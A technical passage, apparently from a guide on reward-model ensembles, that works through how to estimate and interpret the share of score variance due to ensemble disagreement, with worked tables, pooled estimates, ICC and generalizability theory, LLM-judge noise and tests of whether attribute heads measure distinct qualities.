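The row averages lie 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 points from the overall average of 3.0. The squares of these distances sum to 5, so $MS_R = 3 \times 5 / 3 = 5$. The residual for response A and member 1 is 1.1 − 1.5 − 2.5 + 3.0 = 0.1. Eight of the twelve residuals are 0.1 or −0.1 and the other four are zero, so $MS_E = 0.08/6 = 0.0133$. The response variance is (5 − 0.0133)/3 = 1.662, and the uncertainty share is 0.0133/1.676, or 0.8%.

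The members' averages range from 2.5 to 3.5, yet all three members rank the responses in the same order. If the developer counted these offsets as uncertainty, the share would rise to 13.5%, about 17 times the correct figure. The mean square for members, calculated from the column averages, is 1.0, so the offset variance is (1.0 − 0.0133)/4 = 0.247. Adding this to the numerator and the denominator gives 0.260/1.922, or 13.5%. Offsets cancel in best-of-n selection, DPO pairs and GRPO, so the extra 12.7 percentage points could not affect any of them.

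### A table with a high share

The same three members now score the coherence of the same four responses:

| Coherence | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Response B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Response C | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Response D | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

This time there are no offsets. The squared distances of the row averages from 4.0 sum to 0.34, so $MS_R = 0.34$. Eight residuals are 0.3 or −0.3 and four are zero, so $MS_E = 0.72/6 = 0.12$. The response variance is (0.34 − 0.12)/3 = 0.073, and the uncertainty share is 0.12/0.193, or 62%. The members' scores order four of the six pairs of responses inconsistently. For example, member 2 scores response C above D, while the other two score D above C.

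The 62% figure applies to a single member. If the developer uses the average of all three members as the reward, the residuals partly cancel and their variance falls to 0.12/3 = 0.04. They then account for 0.04/0.113, or 35%, of the variance of the ensemble mean. For an average over all $M$ members, this share simplifies to $MS_E/MS_R$, here 0.12/0.34.

The coherence residuals are three times as large as the helpfulness residuals, so their variance is nine times as large. The response variance for coherence is also about 1/23 of that for helpfulness. Even if the members had disagreed about coherence as little as they did about helpfulness, the ensemble part would have been 15% of the coherence variance.

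Multiplying all of an attribute's scores by a constant doesn't change the share, so a developer can compare an attribute scored from 0 to 1 with one scored from 0 to 4. However, differences in scale between members can distort the share. If one member gives three responses 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 1, 3 and 5, the share is 20% even though both members rank the responses in the same order. Before running the analysis, the developer should check whether some members spread their scores much more widely than others across the whole dataset. If so, dividing each member's scores by their typical spread within a prompt will remove most of this difference.

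### Negative estimates

If $MS_E$ is larger than $MS_R$, the estimated response variance is negative and the formula gives a share above 100%. A true variance can't be negative. The estimate is negative because the responses' average scores differ by less than we would expect from residual disagreement alone, so the table provides no evidence that the members' scores reflect any common difference between the responses.

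Small tables often produce negative estimates of the response variance. With four responses, three ensemble members and normally distributed effects, the estimate is negative 55% of the time if the true variance is zero. If the true variances equal those in the coherence table, it is still negative for 21% of prompts.

Even a positive estimate from one prompt can be very imprecise. Under the same assumption of normality, the 95% confidence interval for the coherence share runs from 7% to 100%. The interval for helpfulness runs from 0.05% to 5%, so one table is enough to show that the helpfulness share is low.

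### Combining many prompts

The remedy is to score responses to a few hundred prompts and pool the variances. For each prompt, the developer calculates the two sums of squares separately, then adds them up over prompts and divides by the total degrees of freedom:

$$MS_R = \frac{\sum_p SS_{R,p}}{\sum_p (N_p-1)}, \qquad MS_E = \frac{\sum_p SS_{E,p}}{(M-1)\sum_p (N_p-1)}.$$

The share is then calculated only once, from the pooled values. If 200 prompts had the same true variances as the coherence table, the 95% interval would narrow to roughly 57% to 67%.

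Averaging the shares of individual prompts usually gives a worse answer than pooling the variances. Suppose two prompts both have a residual disagreement of 0.02, but the response variance is 1.98 for one and 0.02 for the other. Their shares are 1% and 50%, which average to 25.5%. The pooled share is 0.04/2.04, or 2%, because differences between responses account for nearly all the combined variance. With real data, single-prompt shares are also noisy, and some exceed 100% because the estimated response variance is negative. Replacing these negative estimates with zero before averaging biases the result. With four responses, three members and no true response variance, the average estimated response variance would be about an eighth of the residual disagreement, giving a share of 89% instead of 100%. The developer should keep negative values while pooling and set only a negative final estimate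 to zero. If the pooled estimate remains clearly negative over hundreds of prompts, the members' residuals are probably not independent, which could happen if a training penalty pushed the members apart.

A pooled share gives more weight to prompts with widely spread scores, so it can hide a set of prompts on which the members mostly disagree. This matters more when GRPO divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, because a prompt with small, mostly random score differences then counts as much as any other. Calculating a pooled share for each broad type of prompt, such as conversation, coding and safety, is therefore also worthwhile.

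Analysing each prompt separately avoids two errors that arise when all prompts are pooled in one table. First, pooling counts differences between prompts as response variance. If the average coherence score varied between prompts with a variance of 0.5, the 62% share would appear to be 0.12/0.693, or 17%. Second, pooling removes only each member's overall offset, so any part of an offset that changes from prompt to prompt would remain in the residuals and raise the share.

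The share of variance that lies between prompts depends on the data. For human ratings of helpfulness, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated it at 26% on the HelpSteer validation set and close to zero on the HelpSteer2 validation set.

Differences between prompts do matter when a developer uses a reward model to filter a dataset, because the filter compares responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had six reward models each choose the top-scoring 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts. Human raters had given the chosen responses an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then adjusted each score by subtracting the mean score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the chosen responses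 fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The prompt-level part of the scores therefore carried information about helpfulness. A developer who wants an uncertainty share for this kind of filtering should include the variance between prompts in the denominator and count any offset that varies from prompt to prompt as uncertainty.

### A confidence interval for the share

The intervals above assume normality and the same variances on every prompt. Real data will often violate both assumptions, and a bootstrap over prompts needs neither. The developer draws as many prompts as the dataset contains, with replacement, keeps all responses and members for each drawn prompt, and recalculates the pooled share. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated shares gives the interval. If the developer uses the same draws for every attribute, the results also give an interval for the difference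 between two attributes' shares.

This interval treats the ensemble as fixed, so it doesn't show how much the share would change with a different set of members. Resampling members in the same way would understate their disagreement, because copies of the same member give identical scores. With five members, the estimated disagreement would be 20% too low on average. A simpler check is to leave out one member at a time. If leaving out one member changes the share greatly, that member produces much of the disagreement, and the developer should look for a fault in its training.

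### Intraclass correlation and generalizability theory

Statisticians have long used the same calculation to assess human raters. An intraclass correlation (ICC) is the proportion of the variance in a set of ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. Its versions differ in how they treat a rater's offset, the tendency to give high or low marks overall. ICC(3,1), which measures consistency, ignores the offset, while ICC(2,1), which measures absolute agreement, counts it as error. The uncertainty share is one minus ICC(3,1). In the helpfulness table, ICC(3,1) is 0.992 and ICC(2,1) is 0.865, which correspond to the correct share of 0.8% and the inflated share of 13.5%. A one-way analysis, which doesn't record which member gave which score, gives 14.1%. A share calculated from software that reports "the ICC" without naming the version could therefore be far off.

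Generalizability theory extends this idea to several sources of error. It grew out of educational testing, where a student's mark may depend on the examiner, the question and the day. The theory separates relative decisions, such as ranking students, from absolute ones, such as deciding who reaches the pass mark. A member's offset doesn't affect the choice of the best of several responses, which is a relative decision, but it can change which responses are discarded for a coherence score below 3, which is an absolute one.

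The theory also predicts what would happen with a different number of raters. For the mean of $K$ members, the share is

$$U_K = \frac{\sigma_e^2/K}{\sigma_e^2/K + \sigma_\rho^2}.$$

With the variances from the coherence table, the ensemble part's share of the variance in the average score falls from 62% for one member to 25% for five and 14% for ten. Getting below 10% would take 15 members. This prediction assumes that new members differ from one another as much as the existing ones do. Averaging does not reduce errors that all members share.

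### Judges that change their scores

A reward model gives a response practically the same score every time. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses with three reward models on a different type of GPU and at a different numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher. A language model prompted to act as a judge is less stable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models 50 times each which of two responses was better. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's majority verdict on the question. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the output deterministic, reduced these figures to 2.8% and 7.9%.

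If an ensemble consists of judges, the score model therefore needs another term. For call $j$ to judge $m$,

$$s_{imj} = \mu + \rho_i + o_m + e_{im} + c_{imj},$$

where $c_{imj}$ is call noise, with variance $\sigma_c^2$. The developer calls each judge $J$ times per response, with $J$ at least 2, and averages the variances among repeated calls to estimate $\sigma_c^2$. The two-way analysis then uses each judge's average score for each response. The formula for response variance stays the same, but $MS_E$ now contains $\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_c^2/J$, so the lasting disagreement between judges is $MS_E - \hat\sigma_c^2/J$. With only one call per judge, the analysis can't separate the two.

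The way to reduce ensemble variance depends on whether it comes from call noise or from differences between judges. Suppose the coherence table came from three judges called once each, and repeated calls showed that 0.08 of the 0.12 was call noise. Averaging four calls to one judge would reduce the ensemble share from 62% to 45%, and an unlimited number of calls would reduce it to 35%. One call to each of the three judges would also reduce it to 35%, with far fewer calls. If call noise made up nearly all of the 0.12, repeated calls to one judge would work about as well as adding judges. When a judge's output probabilities are available, using the expected rating avoids sampling noise without repeated calls. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this for open models and averaged ten sampled ratings for closed ones.

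Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a version of this analysis for a single judge. They trained a language model for legal, tax and news work with rewards from judges, with a separate reward for each of several qualities, such as relevance, style and factual support. Before using a reward, they scored a fixed set of responses several times with an unchanged judge and compared the judge's noise $\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2$ with the spread $\sigma_{\text{adv}}^2$ of single-call scores among responses to one prompt:

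$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{adv}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2} - 1 .$$

The single-call spread contains real differences and noise, so subtracting one from the ratio removes the noise's contribution. Their estimate of the real differences is $(MS_R - MS_{\text{judge}})/J$, where $MS_{\text{judge}}$ is the average variance among repeated calls. This is the same estimate of response variance as before, with calls in place of members. Calls have no offsets to remove, because the third call for one response is unrelated to the third call for another. The judge's noise share is $1/(1+\text{SNR}^2)$, which is 50% for an SNR of 1, 20% for 2 and 10% for 3. The coherence table's 62% corresponds to an SNR of 0.78.

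Chen and colleagues call the ratio an imperfect diagnostic, but they found that it helped predict whether a reward would improve during training. They used it to reject judges, grading prompts and other settings whose scores were mostly noise, and did not try to maximise it. They also had experts compare the judges' scores with their own assessments, because a judge that consistently gives worse responses higher scores would also have a high ratio. They preferred rubrics with four to six separate criteria to one overall mark, because a judge giving an overall mark has to weigh several qualities against one another and may do so differently each time.

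### Measured splits

Published measurements cover parts of this calculation, mostly for single scores. The most detailed data on offsets come from Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models. The first three columns of numbers below are theirs, and the last two follow from the formulas above, assuming that preferred and rejected responses have similar score variances.

| RewardBench prompts | Score variance, mean | Gap variance, mean | Gap variance, median | Residual disagreement | Part of score variance due to offsets |
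|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 1.19 | 72% |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 92% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 99% |

Offsets account for most of the score variance everywhere, but residual disagreement is about 26 times as large on Chat as on Reasoning. The means of the gap variance are well above the medians, so a minority of prompts must produce much of the disagreement, which is a good reason to bootstrap over prompts rather than use formulas that assume equal variances.

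*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, appears to report the same ensemble. Both papers describe ten heads on a frozen backbone, trained on about 50,000 comparisons for the same number of steps, and both give 3.81 as the lowest median score variance, so they should count as one measurement. The earlier paper concludes that the heads disagree about more than offsets. The later figures support this for Chat but hardly for Reasoning. Fully separate models might disagree more than these heads, which share a backbone.

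These figures are not enough to calculate an uncertainty share, because neither paper reports the response variance. For ten members and two responses per prompt, the share depends on the gap variance $V$ and the typical gap $D$ in the ensemble's mean scores (the root mean square over prompts):

$$U = \frac{V}{V + D^2 - V/10}.$$

On Reasoning, where $V$ is 0.09, the share would be 8% if the typical gap were 1 point and 74% if it were 0.2. The low disagreement might mean that the heads reliably distinguish good solutions from bad ones. It might also mean that the backbone represents the two solutions almost identically, in which case every head would give them nearly equal scores.

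Yagubyan reports an actual split for the two OpenAI judges, which also scored two responses to each of 29 questions 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. Of the variance in these scores, 55.3% lay between questions, which the paper describes as genuine differences in quality, and 44.7% lay within questions, which it describes as noise. But the between-question part isn't the response variance, because it can be large even when both responses to the same question get equal scores. This happens, for example, if both responses to one question score 10 and both responses to another score 8.

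Other figures in the paper suggest that the noise share for comparing two responses to one question is much higher than 44.7%. The average gap between the two responses' mean scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If the root-mean-square gap were 0.275, the midpoint of these averages, the response variance would be about 0.04. The variance within questions was 0.36, so noise would make up about 90% of the total. Large gaps on a few questions would lower this share, but the root-mean-square gap would have to be 0.94 for it to fall to 44.7%. The study is a deliberately hard case, since both responses to each question were good.

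Yagubyan's intraclass correlations have the same limitation. They were 0.575 and 0.774 for the two judges, which would leave 43% and 23% of the variance as error. Both percentages are below the within-question figure of 44.7%, which combines the judges, so that figure probably includes some variance other than call noise.

The nearest thing to a measured uncertainty share for an attribute comes from a detail in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski' training experiments. They trained small Qwen3 models to predict helpfulness ratings and found that retraining the same configuration reversed the order of 15% to 19% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. If scores are roughly normal, two members will order a random pair differently with probability

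$$\frac{\arccos(1-U)}{\pi}.$$

Their result then implies an uncertainty share of about 11% to 17%. By the same formula, two members with the 62% share in the coherence table would disagree on about 38% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The experiments don't compare attributes. The researchers also tested ArmoRM and two other multi-attribute models, but they used only one trained copy of each and scored responses with only the helpfulness head.

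## What a high uncertainty share means for an attribute's scores

An attribute's uncertainty share determines how often two ensemble members agree about which of two responses is better on that attribute. This helps developers decide which uses of the scores are safe. No published study appears to report the share for each attribute, so figures in this section without a cited source come from formulas and constructed examples.

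### How often two members agree

Take two random responses to one prompt. Each member's score gap contains the difference that all members have in common, plus the member's own residuals. The gaps from two members therefore have a correlation of $1-U$. For normally distributed scores, this leads to the earlier formula for how often two members disagree. The probability that they agree is

$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin(1-U)}{\pi}.$$

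In terms of $U$, the earlier formula for the share of an average over $M$ members becomes

$$U_M = \frac{U}{U + M(1-U)}.$$

A share of 20% for one member is fairly harmless, but at 80% two members agree little more often than two coin tosses would:

| Share for one member | Two members agree on a random pair | Share for the mean of five members | Two five-member ensembles agree | Members needed for a share of 20% |
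|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79.5% | 5% | 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 17% | 81% | 4 |
| 80% | 56.4% | 44% | 69% | 16 |
| 90% | 53.2% | 64% | 62% | 36 |

As before, these figures assume that residuals are independent and that new members differ as much as the existing ones do. They also assume that members' residuals are equally large and that the share is about the same for every prompt.

The weakest assumption is probably that every prompt has the same uncertainty share. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) measured disagreement in a five-member single-score ensemble on 37,614 response pairs from UltraFeedback. For each pair, it computed the variance of the members' predicted probabilities that one response would be preferred. The mean variance was more than twice the median, and the 99th percentile was about fifteen times the median. Only 8.9% of pairs had a variance above 0.02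 (a standard deviation of 14 percentage points).

When disagreement is this uneven, a pooled share can give a misleading rate of agreement. Suppose the response variance is 1 on every prompt, while residual disagreement is zero on 90% of prompts and 10 on the rest. The pooled share is 50%, for which the formula gives 67% agreement. But the members agree on every pair from the first group and on 53% of pairs from the second, or 95% overall. A developer should therefore count how often members agree as well as calculate it from the share. If the counted rate is much higher than the calculated one, a minority of prompts probably causes most of the disagreement.

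### Close responses

A high share does the most damage when the developer needs to rank responses with similar scores. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of one member's scores within a prompt, $\sqrt{\sigma_\rho^2+\sigma_e^2}$. If one member finds a gap of $g$ between two responses, the best estimate of the gap that all members have in common is only $(1-U)g$. Another member will give the same order with probability

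$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-U)\,g}{s\sqrt{2U(2-U)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Gap found by one member | $U$ = 20% | $U$ = 50% | $U$ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5s$ | 68% | 58% | 53% |
| $s$ | 83% | 66% | 56% |
| $2s$ | 97% | 79% | 61% |

Suppose the original model scored two responses 0.3 points apart on coherence, as in the earlier example. With the variances from the worked coherence table, where the uncertainty share was 62%, a retrained model would have a 58% chance of ranking them in the same order. The best estimate of the common gap is 0.11 points.

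Ranking close responses well matters because people often prefer one of them. HelpSteer2-Preference found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness ratings were equal. But its training data excludes the hardest pairs, which are the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero and those on which annotators disagreed widely. Excluding them raised agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.88, but it also means that reward models trained on the filtered data see few near-ties.

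Best-of-n selection loses accuracy in the same way. Selecting the response with the highest attribute score from one member gives an expected gain in the common score that is $\sqrt{1-U}$ times the gain from selecting by the average of a very large ensemble. That is 89% of the gain at an uncertainty share of 20%, 71% at 50% and 45% at 80%. The winning response's score also overstates its lead, because a response is more likely to win if its residual is high.

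### Thresholds, explanations and reweighting

Suppose a developer uses one ensemble member's scores to discard the lowest tenth of responses for coherence. At an uncertainty share of 20%, a second member would place about 56% of those responses in its own lowest tenth. The overlap would fall to about 32% at a share of 50% and 17% at 80%, compared with 10% by chance. If the threshold applies across prompts, the developer should use the version of the share described earlier for filtering a dataset. A developer who needs a threshold on an unstable attribute can discard only the responses that most members place below it, and send any others on which the members disagree to a person.

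A high share also makes explanations of a reward less reliable, even when the ranking of the responses is stable. A developer might explain that response A won because it was more coherent, when a retrained model would have scored B higher on coherence and still ranked A first because of its helpfulness. A simple precaution is to calculate each attribute's contribution to the composite gap, $w_a(s_{A,a}-s_{B,a})$, separately for every ensemble member, and to mention the attribute only if nearly all the contributions have the same sign.

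Some developers let users change the weights, for instance to favour coherent answers over detailed ones. Putting more weight on an unstable attribute makes the composite less stable. If we combine the worked helpfulness and coherence tables using the HelpSteer2 weights of 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.45 for coherence, the composite has an uncertainty share of 5%. Raising the coherence weight to 1.5 increases the share to 17%, and using coherence alone gives that attribute's own share of 62%.

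Learning the weights from a user's choices adds another source of error. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to create reward heads without attribute labels. The method takes the differences between the backbone's representations of preferred and rejected responses, and uses each main direction of variation as a head. To adapt to a new preference, it gives more weight to heads that predict a few example choices well. With 100 heads on a 2-billion-parameter reward model and five examples, accuracy on user-friendliness averaged 79%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across 20 random sets of examples. With three examples, the results were unstable, and using fewer heads could be better.

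The heads in Luo and colleagues' experiment were fixed, so the variation came from the choice of examples. Retraining unstable heads would add to it. The experiment also included an ordinary ensemble of trained heads on a common backbone. Reweighting those heads barely helped, with an overall accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 71.4% for a single head. Luo and colleagues suggest that the trained heads were too similar. An ensemble whose heads barely differ may show very little uncertainty, but it leaves the user no meaningful choice between heads.

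### Averages over many responses

Averages can be reliable even when individual scores are not. For example, a developer might compare the average coherence of two policies over 1,000 responses each, using a reward model whose residuals have a standard deviation of 0.35. If the residuals are independent, they contribute a standard error of about 0.015 points to the difference between the averages. A constant offset in an ensemble member's scores cancels out of the difference if the same member scores both policies.

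However, the residuals may not be independent. If one member scores bulleted lists higher than the other members do, and one policy writes more of them, that policy's average will be raised no matter how many responses the developer scores. The developer can check for this by calculating the difference between the two policies separately for each member. If five members give differences of 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13, the result is stable even if their scores for individual responses often differ. If the differences range from −0.2 to 0.3, scoring more responses won't resolve the disagreement.

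### When the composite is more reliable than its parts

The uncertainty shares of the attributes do not determine the share of the composite. Suppose two attributes have equal weights, equal response variances $\sigma_\rho^2$ and equal residual disagreements $\sigma_e^2$. Let $r_\rho$ be the correlation between the attributes' common scores across responses, and $r_e$ the correlation between their residuals. The composite's share is

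$$U_{\text{comp}} = \frac{\sigma_e^2(1+r_e)}{\sigma_e^2(1+r_e) + \sigma_\rho^2(1+r_\rho)}.$$

The composite is more reliable than its parts if $r_\rho$ is greater than $r_e$, and less reliable if $r_\rho$ is smaller. The following cases are constructed, with $\sigma_\rho^2 = 1$ throughout:

| $\sigma_e^2$ | Share of each attribute | $r_\rho$ | $r_e$ | Composite response variance | Composite residual disagreement | Composite share |
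|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 9% | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 60% |

In the second row, members agree on the composite score but not on how to divide it among the attributes. One member gives a response too much credit for correctness and too little for helpfulness, while another does the opposite. This can happen when training fits the composite score to human preferences, because these offsetting errors leave it unchanged. The policy can then learn from a reliable reward even though the attribute scores do not reliably explain it.

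In the last row, each attribute is reliable, but responses that do well on one do badly on the other, so the large common differences nearly cancel in the composite and leave mostly residuals. A developer who checked only the two attribute shares would miss this. Helpfulness and harmlessness may behave this way on dangerous requests, where a detailed answer is helpful but a refusal is safer.

The third row is probably more typical of heads that learn from ratings. For linear heads on a frozen backbone, the correlation between two attributes' residuals equals the correlation between their label errors if the labels cover the same responses. An annotator who likes a response overall may rate it too highly on every attribute, which makes the correlation positive. Zhang and colleagues similarly assume in their theory that errors in the attribute labels correlate positively with the error in the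 overall preference label.

Lou and colleagues instead treat attributes as independent when they add up the aleatoric variances of their heads. Applied to ensemble disagreement, that assumption would give a composite residual variance of 2.0 in each of the first three rows, but the correct figures are 2.0, 0.4 and 3.0. It is safer to calculate the composite score for every member and response, then run the two-way analysis on those scores. If each member has its own gating network, as it would after a full retraining of ArmoRM, the calculation should use each member's own weights, because the weights may also differ between members.

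### Responses that hardly differ

The worked coherence table showed that a narrow range of responses raises the share. When this is the main cause of a high share, the head may be fine. If every response to a prompt is perfectly coherent, even an excellent coherence head will have a share near 100%, because only the small residuals remain.

A similar effect appears among HelpSteer2's human annotators. The paper measures their agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. This version is close to an intraclass correlation, so one minus kappa is roughly the annotators' equivalent of the uncertainty share, with rater offsets counted as error. The first three columns of numbers below come from Wang and colleagues. The last two are rough estimates from the final kappa and the published standard deviations, assuming that each published rating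 averages three annotators' marks.

| Attribute | Kappa, first annotations | Kappa, after improvements | Kappa, final | Variance between responses | Variance between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
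| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

By this estimate, annotators disagreed no more about coherence than about helpfulness. The kappa for coherence is low because the variance in coherence across responses was only about a fifth of the variance in helpfulness. Annotators may also have agreed easily on the many plainly coherent responses and with difficulty on the rest. A single average would not show this difference.

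The final kappas also overstate how well a new group of annotators would agree. Wang and colleagues collected up to five ratings for each response and kept the three that agreed best. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and about half of all annotations were left out of the dataset. In the last step, they dropped responses whose helpfulness ratings were far apart, but set no such limit for the other attributes. That step raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness but by only 0.011 for complexity.

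The developer can test whether narrow variation is the cause by scoring responses that are known to differ on the attribute. For coherence, these could be responses with shuffled sentences, or HelpSteer2 responses that annotators rated far apart. If the residual disagreement stays at 0.12 but the response variance rises from 0.073 to 1.0, the share falls from 62% to 11%, and the head can distinguish large differences in coherence. It still can't rank the original responses, but the developer may not need it to if nearly all of them are coherent enough.

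Developers can also compare the residual variances directly. If two attributes have the same rating scale and similar residual variances but very different uncertainty shares, the shares differ because the responses vary more on one attribute than on the other. If the heads use different scales, this comparison only works after the developer converts the scores to common units, such as rating points.

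### Too few labels, or inconsistent ones

If the residual variance itself is large, a shortage of good labels may be the cause. In the previous formula for linear heads, sampling variance is proportional to the variance of the label noise and, for a given mix of responses, inversely proportional to the number of labelled responses. A developer can test for a shortage by training one ensemble on half the labels and another on all of them. If the residual variance falls from 0.12 to about 0.06 while the response variance stays at 0.073, the share drops from 62% to 45%, and collecting more labels should reduce it further.

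If doubling the data barely reduces the disagreement, the developer should look for another cause. Members may differ because they started from different random weights or because their adapters learned different features. The developer should also repeat the test with several random halves of the data, because one half may contain unusually good or bad labels. Each comparison should report the response variance beside the share, because members trained on few labels may give nearly the same score to every response, making both variances small.

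The learning curve can show that more labels would help, but it can't distinguish scarce labels from inconsistent ones, because both produce the same kind of variance. To tell which problem it is, the developer can ask new annotators to rate a few hundred responses on the attribute and compare their ratings with the originals. If the two sets agree well on responses that clearly differ, the labels are consistent but too few. If they don't, the rubric may be unclear, and the developer should read the disputed responses before paying for more ratings.

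### Inputs unlike the training data

Members may also disagree because the responses are unlike their training data. The developer can test for this by refining the earlier comparison of ordinary and unusual responses. This means grouping responses by their distance from the training data in the backbone's representation and comparing residual disagreement between groups. The share alone can mislead because unusual responses may also differ more from one another, so residual disagreement may rise while the share stays the same.

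Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used one such measure of distance in *Probing Preference Representations*. They grouped the representations of rated responses into clusters for each of six attributes, then measured how far a new response lay from the nearest cluster centre. During PPO training, they skipped any response too far from every centre. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with about 57% for ordinary PPO and 54% when they discarded the same number of responses at random.

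This suggests that the distance gives some indication of whether a reward is reliable. However, the experiment used a single-score reward model, the win rates come from one random seed, and the cut-off distance of 140 is specific to that model. Before applying the method to attribute scores, a developer should check whether more distant responses have more residual disagreement on each attribute, since an unusual topic might affect correctness much more than verbosity.

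### Attributes that the model cannot tell apart

Some attribute heads mostly measure something other than the attribute they are named for. A coherence head, for example, might give high scores to helpful responses because coherence and helpfulness nearly always occur together in the training data. If all the ensemble members score helpfulness in place of coherence, they will agree and the uncertainty share will be low. The share will be high if the members weight the two qualities differently, which can happen when the training data don't determine how much each should count.

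A developer can look for this by removing the part of the coherence score that helpfulness predicts. Suppose coherence has a response variance of 0.40 and a residual disagreement of 0.10, which gives a share of 20%, and helpfulness accounts for 0.38 of the response variance and 0.02 of the residual disagreement. Removing helpfulness leaves a response variance of 0.02 and a residual disagreement of 0.08, so the share rises to 80%. The coherence score is stable, but the members hardly agree about anything specific to coherence. On real scores, the developer fits one slope for all members and prompts, multiplies each member's helpfulness score by it, subtracts the result from that member's coherence score, and repeats the two-way analysis.

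ArmoRM's scores give some reason to suspect this problem. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compared correlations between the human ratings in the original HelpSteer dataset with correlations between ArmoRM's scores on newly generated responses:

| Attribute compared with helpfulness | Correlation in the ratings | Correlation in ArmoRM's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.91 |
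| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.10 to 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | −0.16 to −0.07 |

ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness scores are nearly interchangeable on these responses, and its coherence score is almost as similar to them. The training data contain few examples that could teach it to tell these attributes apart. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* found that helpfulness and correctness favour opposite responses in less than 3% of the pairs that differ on both attributes. For helpfulness and coherence, the figure is 6% to 7%.

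The higher correlations do not prove that the heads fail to distinguish the attributes. Random errors in individual ratings lower the correlation between two attributes, and a good model would average out many of these errors. The new responses also come from a different source and may vary in other ways. Any such failure isn't general, since complexity and verbosity remain well separated from helpfulness. To test whether the heads distinguish correctness from coherence, the developer needs responses in which one changes and the other doesn't.

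Comparing two heads' weights is not enough to tell whether they measure different things, because the correlation between their scores also depends on the features that the weights multiply. *reward-lens* can extract the weight vector of each of ArmoRM's 19 heads, but two heads with nearly perpendicular vectors can still have highly correlated scores. For example, if one head uses only feature 1, the other uses only feature 2, and the features have a correlation of 0.98, the heads' weights are perpendicular but their scores also have a correlation of 0.98.

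### Rewriting responses to test a head

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson et al., 2025) tests whether a reward model responds to one attribute or to others that usually accompany it. The method has a language model rewrite a response to change only the target attribute, for example by turning a negative film review into a positive one. The difference between the two rewards should then show the effect of sentiment. In practice the language model also corrects typos and improves the formatting, and those changes may affect the reward too.

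RATE corrects for this by rewriting twice. For a response $y$ that lacks the attribute, let $\text{Re}(y,1)$ be a version with the attribute added, and $\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)$ a version of that rewrite with the attribute removed again. The estimated effect is

$$\delta = R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

Both texts have gone through the rewriting model, so the corrections it usually makes appear in both and cancel out. For responses that already have the attribute, the order is reversed. Reber and colleagues found that comparing two rewritten texts was necessary with ArmoRM. When they reversed the sentiment of a set of responses and then reversed it back, the distribution of ArmoRM's rewards did not return to the original.

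The same calculation works for separate attribute heads. The developer rewrites responses to change their coherence and measures the effect on every head, in units of each head's standard deviation. If this moves the helpfulness score as much as the coherence score, and rewriting responses to change their helpfulness also moves both scores equally, the model probably doesn't distinguish the two attributes. One of these results alone would not be enough, because an incoherent answer really is less helpful. Repeating the calculation for each ensemble member also shows whether the effect is similar across members.

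The method relies on two assumptions that may fail for coherence. The rewriting model must introduce the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions, and the effect of those changes on the reward must not depend on the level of the target attribute. A language model told to make a text less coherent might add factual errors, which it would not do when making the text more coherent. A person should therefore read a sample of the rewrites.

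A test that takes less work uses existing ratings. A developer can choose pairs from HelpSteer2 whose ratings differ by at least two points on one attribute and by at most one on the others, then check how often each head prefers the response rated higher on that attribute. The head named after the attribute should do so most often. Pairs that differ mainly in correctness will be scarce because correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94 in this dataset.

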